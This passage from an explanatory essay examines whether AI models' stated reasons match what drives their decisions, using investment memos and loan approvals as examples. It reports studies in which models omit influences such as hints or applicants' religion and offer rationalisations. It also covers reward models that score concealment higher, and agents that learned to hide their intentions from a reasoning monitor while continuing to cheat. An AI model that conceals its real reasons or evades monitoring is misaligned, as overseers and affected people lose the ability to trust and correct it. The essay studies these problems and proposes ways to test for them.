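| Explain how to get to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
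| Same, but hide the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| Same, with a stronger warning | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write an abstract plan first, then follow it | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

Telling the model to hide the answer made its text look slightly less dependent on the answer but made its word choice more dependent on it. Peng and colleagues compare this to asking someone not to think of a white bear, because the model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it. This is a problem for training data like the loan justifications described earlier, which had to hide a correction, because such text can look more like fresh reasoning while depending more on the answer.

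Results were better when the model first wrote a plan of abstract steps, such as "calculate the ratio", without any values. Because the model could still see the answer, this reduced the answer's influence but didn't remove it.

Peng and colleagues then trained models on 100,000 examples of each kind. On a set of competition maths problems, Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% before training. It scored 33.3% after training on ordinary backward reasoning, 40.0% after training on text written from plans, and 44.2% when the plan-based method used a specially trained teacher.

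The researchers also blame the training questions, which contained little advanced maths. All the methods used the same questions, so the gap between 33.3% and 40.0% is better evidence about the reasoning than the overall fall is. That gap is only about two problems out of 30.

Backward reasoning did little harm on open-ended questions. In a smaller comparison, models trained on it scored 44.0, against 45.2 for models trained on reasoning that a strong model had produced without seeing the answer. Peng and colleagues suggest that a judge of open-ended answers accepts many different responses, which lets a model make up for poor reasoning. A memo is much closer to an open-ended answer than to a maths problem, so a fund could train a model on backward reasoning, find that its memos read well, and not notice that it performs badly on unfamiliar deals.

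### Unmentioned hints and the reward for leaving them out

Models also leave influences out of their reasoning when they haven't been given an answer to reason towards. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint about the answer to questions, then checked whether models that had used a hint mentioned it in their reasoning. The models often did so less than 20% of the time.

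According to Šekrst, Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding correct answers made the reasoning more faithful at first, but the improvement soon stopped. This fits both sides of the argument, because such a reward can encourage a model to actually use the reasoning it writes, but does not reward it for mentioning everything that influenced it.

A reward model that scores the text can make matters worse by giving honest explanations lower scores. The equal-reward argument depends on both models writing the same thing, but in practice an honest explanation often reads differently.

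*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) tested this with questions that contained a misleading cue, such as an argument for one of the answers. When the cue had changed a model's answer, the researchers ran the model ten times to get two responses with the same answer, one that admitted the cue's influence and one that didn't. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored both on how well they followed instructions. It gave the higher score to the response that didn't admit the influence 63% of the time for one reasoning model and 71% for another.

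The reward model may simply have given lower scores to answers in which the model admitted being swayed by something irrelevant. That preference is natural, and a committee reading memos would probably share it. GPT-4o was also only a stand-in for the developers' reward models, which the researchers could not access.

*Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) found a similar incentive with a dedicated reward model. It compared scores for responses that did or did not acknowledge using a solution supplied in the prompt. It concluded that reward models can encourage a model to conceal steps that break its instructions, because they have no access to that model's internal reasoning.

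Training can turn such a preference into a habit. The method used for Trading-R1 has the model answer the same question several times and gives each answer an advantage,

advantage = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Suppose a model trained on Ben's deals writes two memos recommending the same company. One includes the fact that the founder's school counted in the company's favour and scores 6. The other covers only the team and scores 8. The average is 7 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are −1 and +1. Training makes the model less likely to mention the school, but doesn't discourage it from favouring the school, because both memos recommend investing.

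Bowen Baker and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained agents using a second model that read the agents' reasoning for signs of cheating. Šekrst describes how agents under too much pressure from this training learned to hide their intentions in the text and kept cheating.

A developer might try to avoid the problem by rewarding only the finished memo, not the model's private reasoning. That removes the direct pressure on the reasoning, but Šekrst also cites a warning from Tomek Korbak and colleagues that some pressure remains. The same parameters help produce both texts, so a reward for polished memos can also change the reasoning.

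The developer could instead reward the model for honestly admitting what influenced its decision, if there were some way to check.

### Checking that a memo is true

A developer can check the facts in a model's memo much more easily than what actually drove the model's decision. For *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 memos on 30 public companies over 12 quarters. They split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each claim with the company's official documents from that quarter.

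The documents contradicted only 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the system, but 37% to 41% of memos contained at least one contradicted claim because each memo made about 50 or 60 claims. If every claim had an independent 1.2% chance of being wrong, a memo with 50 claims would contain an error with probability 1 − 0.988⁵⁰, or about 45%. The real figure is lower because some memos contained several errors. Human reviewers agreed with 188 of the 200 contradictions they checked.

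So a fund that uses such memos should check the figures. But the study measured whether the claims were true, not whether they drove a decision. The systems had no market prices and were told not to give unsupported ratings or price targets, so most of the memos probably contained little that could count as an investment decision.

Suppose a model recommends a company because, according to its memo, signed contracts cover 80% of next year's revenue. There are four possibilities:

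| | The claim drove the recommendation | The claim didn't drive it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The documents support the claim | The reason is true and faithful | The reason is true, but it is a rationalisation |
| The documents contradict the claim | The model misread the contracts and acted on its mistake | The reason is false and also a rationalisation |

A fact-checker can tell whether a memo is accurate about the company (the rows) but not whether it gives the model's real reasons (the columns). The lower-left memo is wrong about the company but would help someone find out why the model made a bad recommendation. The upper-right memo would pass every check Luo and colleagues ran, even though it doesn't give the model's real reasons.

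The fund should probably include fact-checking in the reward, since its partners need correct figures. But a fact-checker only compares the text z with the case x, so the reward would still have the form r(x, z, y). Both the analytical model and the shortcut model would learn to quote the contracts correctly.

Readers may wrongly trust a memo's account of the decision because its facts are right. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. They write that the worst case may be the judge taking a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning. A bank would face the same problem if a model refused Daniel's loan because his business was new, but correctly described his debts in its report and gave them as the reason.

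Nobody can directly observe a model's decision process, so researchers rely on indirect tests of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions for different tasks and models.

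## Can a model's stated reasons be tied to what drives its decisions?

Staff at a fund can give a model the same company file thousands of times, change one fact and see whether the decision changes. If it does, that fact is almost by definition a driver of the decision. This is very close to rerunning last year's committee meeting without the rival offer to see whether Maria would still have invested, which the fund can't do.

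Suppose the fund suspects that its model favors companies because a famous fund is investing in them. Staff prepare two versions of a company's file that differ only in whether the famous fund is investing. Because the model's answers can vary, they run it 100 times on each version. If it recommends investing 62 times with the famous fund and 41 times without it, the famous fund's presence raises the recommendation rate by 21 percentage points. Staff then count how many of the 62 memos give the famous fund's presence as a reason, and repeat the test on other companies.

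The test can miss a driver when another fact would have been enough. If either the famous fund or a large contract would be enough for the model to decide the same way, removing only one of them doesn't change the decision. Asking for a rating out of 100 helps, because the rating may fall even when the decision stays the same. Changing one fact can also require changing another. If the famous fund set the price, a version without the fund needs a new explanation for the price, so two things have changed.

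### One sentence in a loan application

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of test and ran it on seven models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. One of their tasks used 2,500 invented loan applications. A language model read a few of them and suggested facts that might matter. For each fact, the system wrote two versions of an application, and the model under test approved or rejected each one.

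Only pairs with different decisions contribute to the net effect. If 150 applicants got the loan only in the first version and 57 only in the second, the net effect is 93 out of 2,500, or 3.7 percentage points.

In tests that changed a loan applicant's religion, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A loan officer who read only one of the explanations would probably have found it reasonable.

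The unmentioned influences on loan decisions were mostly small, between 1.5 and 6 points. They included the applicant's gender, how well they knew English and how formally they wrote. A model could leave out an influence of that size and still describe its main reasons correctly, as the students who chose Tide may have done.

To check their method, Arcuschin and colleagues secretly instructed a model to favour certain facts, and the method detected 85% of these hidden preferences. But it can test only the candidate facts that the first model generates, and a quality check removed 42% of those because the rewritten applications might have differed in other ways.

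A model can mention a fact without admitting that it influenced the decision. Grok 4.1 Fast brought up applicants' backgrounds far more often than the other models, sometimes only to call them irrelevant to the loan. A fund should therefore check whether a memo gives a fact as a reason, not just whether it mentions the fact.

### A thousand invented clients

Testing one fact at a time is slow when there are many. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, varied all the facts at once and estimated their weights afterwards, as in policy capturing. They invented 1,000 clients whose age, income, savings, debts, willingness to take risks and other traits varied almost independently. Four OpenAI models then divided each client's money among 20 investment products and explained their choices.

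For each type of investment, Ross and Lo fitted a simpler statistical model that predicted the allocation from the client's details. They turned the importance of each detail into a share of the total, s, and measured how concentrated the advice was:

concentration = Σ s².

The concentration would be 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if ten details mattered equally, and 1 if only one mattered. For GPT-4o's allocations to shares, it was 0.78, and nearly all of that came from the client's self-reported risk tolerance.

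Ross and Lo report that risk tolerance carried 57% to 88% of the predictive weight across most models. In their detailed results, which cover advice given without web search, only two of the four models fall within that range.

| Model | Weight of risk tolerance for shares | Weight of risk tolerance for bonds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 52% |
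| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 39% |

Ross and Lo argue that suitable advice must reflect how much a client can afford to lose, as well as her risk tolerance. A 70-year-old with few savings may call herself an aggressive investor and still be unable to recover from a crash. Still, relying on risk tolerance isn't obviously wrong, and earlier researchers considered it broadly appropriate.

The prompt asked each model to explain how the client's profile "drove your allocation decisions", so Ross and Lo could have compared the explanations with the fitted weights. Instead, they assessed only the explanations' quality. Two other models compared explanations written with and without web search, for 100 clients per model. They judged how specific and thorough the explanations were, whether they cited market conditions, and how well they fitted the client. An explanation that discussed a client's income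 and debts could do well on this test even if those facts had hardly affected the portfolio.

The missing test would be fairly easy to run on the same data. Someone could count how often each model gave income as a reason and compare that with the weight of income in its allocations.

### Teaching a model preferences and asking for them back

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did compare models' reports with their weights. They used two 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and gave them preferences that nobody could guess:

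1. They invented 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos.
2. Each kind of choice involved five attributes, such as ceiling height. The researchers gave every attribute a random weight from −100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.
3. They trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without ever showing them the weights.
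4. The models made new choices, from which the researchers estimated the weights they were actually using. These closely matched the intended ones, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87.
5. In separate conversations, the models reported how heavily they weighed each attribute. They couldn't see their earlier choices, so they couldn't work out the answer from those.

The researchers then trained the models on accurate reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows how well the reports matched the weights the models used.

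| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reports by the original model, which never learned the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Training on reports also helped with preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This result is harder to interpret, because common sense could guide both a model's choice for a new character and its account of that choice.

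The final correlations are close to those Morris and colleagues found for people choosing homes. As in that study, the question listed every attribute, so the models had no unlisted factor, such as Ben's old school, to leave out.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Learning to choose like Macbeth may also have taught the models to describe Macbeth's tastes. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the evidence for real self-monitoring in models is still insufficient. A model that has learned only a general description of itself may give the wrong reasons for a deal where it didn't follow its normal pattern.

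*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment on newer open models, mainly from the Qwen3 family. Models of all sizes learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of learning to report the new preferences. After training, two smaller models tended to report the opposite of what their choices showed, and the researchers can't explain why. Of two Gemma-4 models, only the larger reported its preferences accurately.

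Atkinson and colleagues also tracked a 32-billion-parameter model during training. At an early stage, its choices matched the intended weights with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports matched its choices with a correlation of only 0.25. Later, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model on reports. So a fund could train a model on its partners' decisions, see that it predicts them well, and stop training before the model can accurately explain its own choices.

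The researchers then looked for the cause inside the model. A model processes text in a series of layers, and as training went on, the preferences moved to earlier ones. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that this made the preferences available to the mechanisms the model already had for describing things. In a 14-billion-parameter model that normally failed to report its preferences, training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers made the reports much more accurate.

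They also measured how much the same internal components affected both choices and reports. The average similarity was 0.34 in models with accurate reports and 0.08 in the others. The two groups' scores overlapped, so this measure can't yet show whether a particular model's account is reliable.

Other kinds of self-report may fail completely. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) asked eight open models whether someone had altered their internal computation, and none did better than chance across 78,000 measurements. That question is more unusual than asking how much ceiling height matters, but the result is a reason to test each kind of self-report separately.

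### Rewarding reasoning that affects the decision

Plunkett and colleagues could train on accurate reports because they had chosen how much weight the model gave each factor. A fund doesn't know its own model's weights in advance, so it might instead reward the model when its decision depends on its written reasoning.

Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, tried this with a model that followed a group conversation and decided whether to speak or stay silent. As in venture investing, doing nothing was usually right. The reward was

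reward = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence).

A wrong decision earned nothing. A right one earned 1 point, or 1.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed it.

The bonus didn't measurably improve faithfulness. The researchers' control test suggests this is because much of the bonus rewarded the model for needing some reasoning before its answer, whatever that reasoning contained. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. Without any reasoning, this model spoke at nearly every opportunity, so anything that disrupted its reasoning pushed it towards speaking.

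The 12.6-point gap between the two figures is better evidence that the content mattered. In three runs trained with the bonus, the gap was 6 to 11 points. With a reward for correct decisions alone, it ranged from −7 to 11 points. Runs with the same reward varied so much that comparing a single run of each could have made either reward look better.

The model also learned little from its confident mistakes during training. The training method compared eight attempts at the same case, so when all eight made the same wrong decision, they all scored zero and the comparison gave the model nothing to learn from.

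A model can depend on written reasoning that omits some of what drove its decision, so even a better test of dependence would not show whether the stated reasons are complete.

### Rewarding the disclosure of drivers

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) directly rewarded a model for disclosing what changed its answers. They inserted a few words or a user's opinion into a question and checked whether the answer changed. The model earned a point if it mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that hadn't. A model that mentioned every insertion would therefore earn no point when its answer hadn't changed.

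The correlation between what changed the answers and what the explanations mentioned rose from near zero to as much as 0.664. In a separate experiment, models trained to predict which insertions would change their answers became good at it but still struggled to mention those influences in their explanations. A model, like a sponsor, may therefore be able to identify an influence and still leave it out.

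The equal-reward argument doesn't apply to this reward, which also depends on a second decision the model makes after the developer changes the case. If the developer changes the right fact, two models that write identical memos can earn different rewards when only one was following the famous fund.

Hase and Potts used a related method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026). They added hints to questions, such as a professor's supposed opinion, and rewarded reasoning that let a second model predict what the first would have answered without the hint. Before training, the second model detected 12% of the cases where a hint changed the answer on one set of logic questions. After training, it detected 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

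The trained models could still follow the hints. In one example, a model reasoned that eating a husband's last doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would change its answer to agree with the user. A fund might prefer a model that ignored the hint, but when the model says it followed one, the fund can at least see the influence and correct for it.

The gains were much narrower than these figures suggest. The second model's score, which balances detections against false alarms, rose by about 35 points for hints in favour of an answer, but barely rose for hints against one. For more general changes to the questions, Hase and Potts found that accuracy rose by only about two points. Cheah and colleagues also found little transfer between inserted words and users' opinions. A fund that trains its model to disclose following a famous fund can't assume the model will also disclose favouring founders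 from a certain school.

### What each part of a memo can teach

A memo and the records around it contain several kinds of label, and a developer who treats them all as "expert reasoning" ignores the differences between them.

| Part | What it supports | How it fails | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checkable claims | Training a model to find and quote facts | A true claim may have had no effect on the decision | Compare it with documents from before the vote |
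| Forecasts with probabilities | Training a model to judge uncertainty | The sponsor may raise them to win approval | Score many of them against results |
| Listed risks | Training a model to look for problems | The template may have required them | See whether the risk led to more investigation, a lower price or a contract term |
| Separate scores | Predicting what each partner thinks | They include personal biases, and the memo may have influenced them | Collect them before partners read the memo, and hide details such as the founder's school at random |
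| Dissents | Training a model to criticise an argument | Partners may keep their doubts private | Compare dissents with scores given in private |
| The decision | Predicting what the committee will approve | The model also learns the committee's unstated habits | Include rejected deals, then change one fact at a time |
| Stated reasons | Training a model to write arguments, and suggesting facts to test | They may be rationalisations | Measure whether each one affects decisions across many cases |

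Claims and forecasts are the safest labels because evidence outside the memo can settle them. A common penalty for a forecast is (p − result)², where p is the stated probability and the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a sponsor thinks revenue has a 60% chance of doubling in two years. If she writes 60%, her expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If she writes 80% to impress the committee, it rises to 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28, so over many forecasts she can expect a lower penalty from writing what she believes.

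This uses results to judge the forecast, not the decision to invest, so a bad result doesn't automatically make the investment a mistake. It needs many forecasts, though, and a memo that only predicts "strong growth" can't be scored. The fund should also track the companies it rejected where possible, or the model will learn only from forecasts good enough to get a deal approved.

Listed risks and dissents are well suited to training a model for a red team, because a red team's job is to find problems whether or not they would have stopped the deal. But a lack of dissent from a claim isn't evidence that the claim was sound.

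The committee's decision is a good label for training a model to predict the committee. A developer who wants a model to make better decisions than the committee needs a second judgment, because the committee's own decision is a poor label for that purpose. The second judgment could come from experienced investors who see the original file without the memo, the decision or the result.

The stated reasons are the least reliable guide to why a fund invested, but they provide a list of facts to change in a test. The fund should add to that list the influences that sponsors rarely write down, including rival deadlines, referrals, the order of meetings and money it has to invest by the end of the year.

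### Separate scores for the decision, the argument and the match

A fund that trains a model to write memos can score whether the recommendation is right, whether the argument is sound, and whether the stated reasons are the ones that drove the recommendation. In a hypothetical example, the model recommends Maria's dental software company and writes two versions of the memo. Staff change four facts in the company's file, one at a time, to see which changes reverse the recommendation.

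| Fact changed | Did the recommendation change? | Reason given in memo A? | Reason given in memo B? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The famous fund isn't investing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Signed contracts cover 40% of next year's revenue instead of 80% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Customer turnover is twice as high | No | Yes | No |
| The founder went to another school | No | No | No |

Memo A is right about two of the four facts, the contracts and the school, so its match score is 0.5. Memo B is right about all four and scores 1. Both recommend investing, which the fund's reviewers consider correct. The reviewers prefer memo A's argument because memo B includes a weak reason, "a famous fund is investing."

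| | Decision | Argument | Match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memo A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Memo B | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |

If the fund rewards only the decision and the argument, memo A wins by 1.9 to 1.6, and training makes the model less likely to mention the famous fund. If the fund adds the match score, memo A loses by 2.4 to 2.6. But if it also counts the argument twice, memo A wins by 3.3 to 3.2. When the scores are added into a single total, good writing can make up for hiding a driver of the decision. The fund could avoid this by counting a memo's argument only if its match score reaches a set minimum.

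The match score can't replace the other two scores. A model that always copies a famous fund and always admits doing so would get a perfect match score and still be a bad investor. To discourage copying, the fund training the model needs training cases where the famous fund is wrong and the decision score penalises following it.

A perfect match also covers only the facts that staff thought to change. The fund should reserve some of those facts for checking and not use them in training. If the match is high for the facts used in training and low for the others, the model has learned which influences the fund looks for, and its memos may still leave out other influences.
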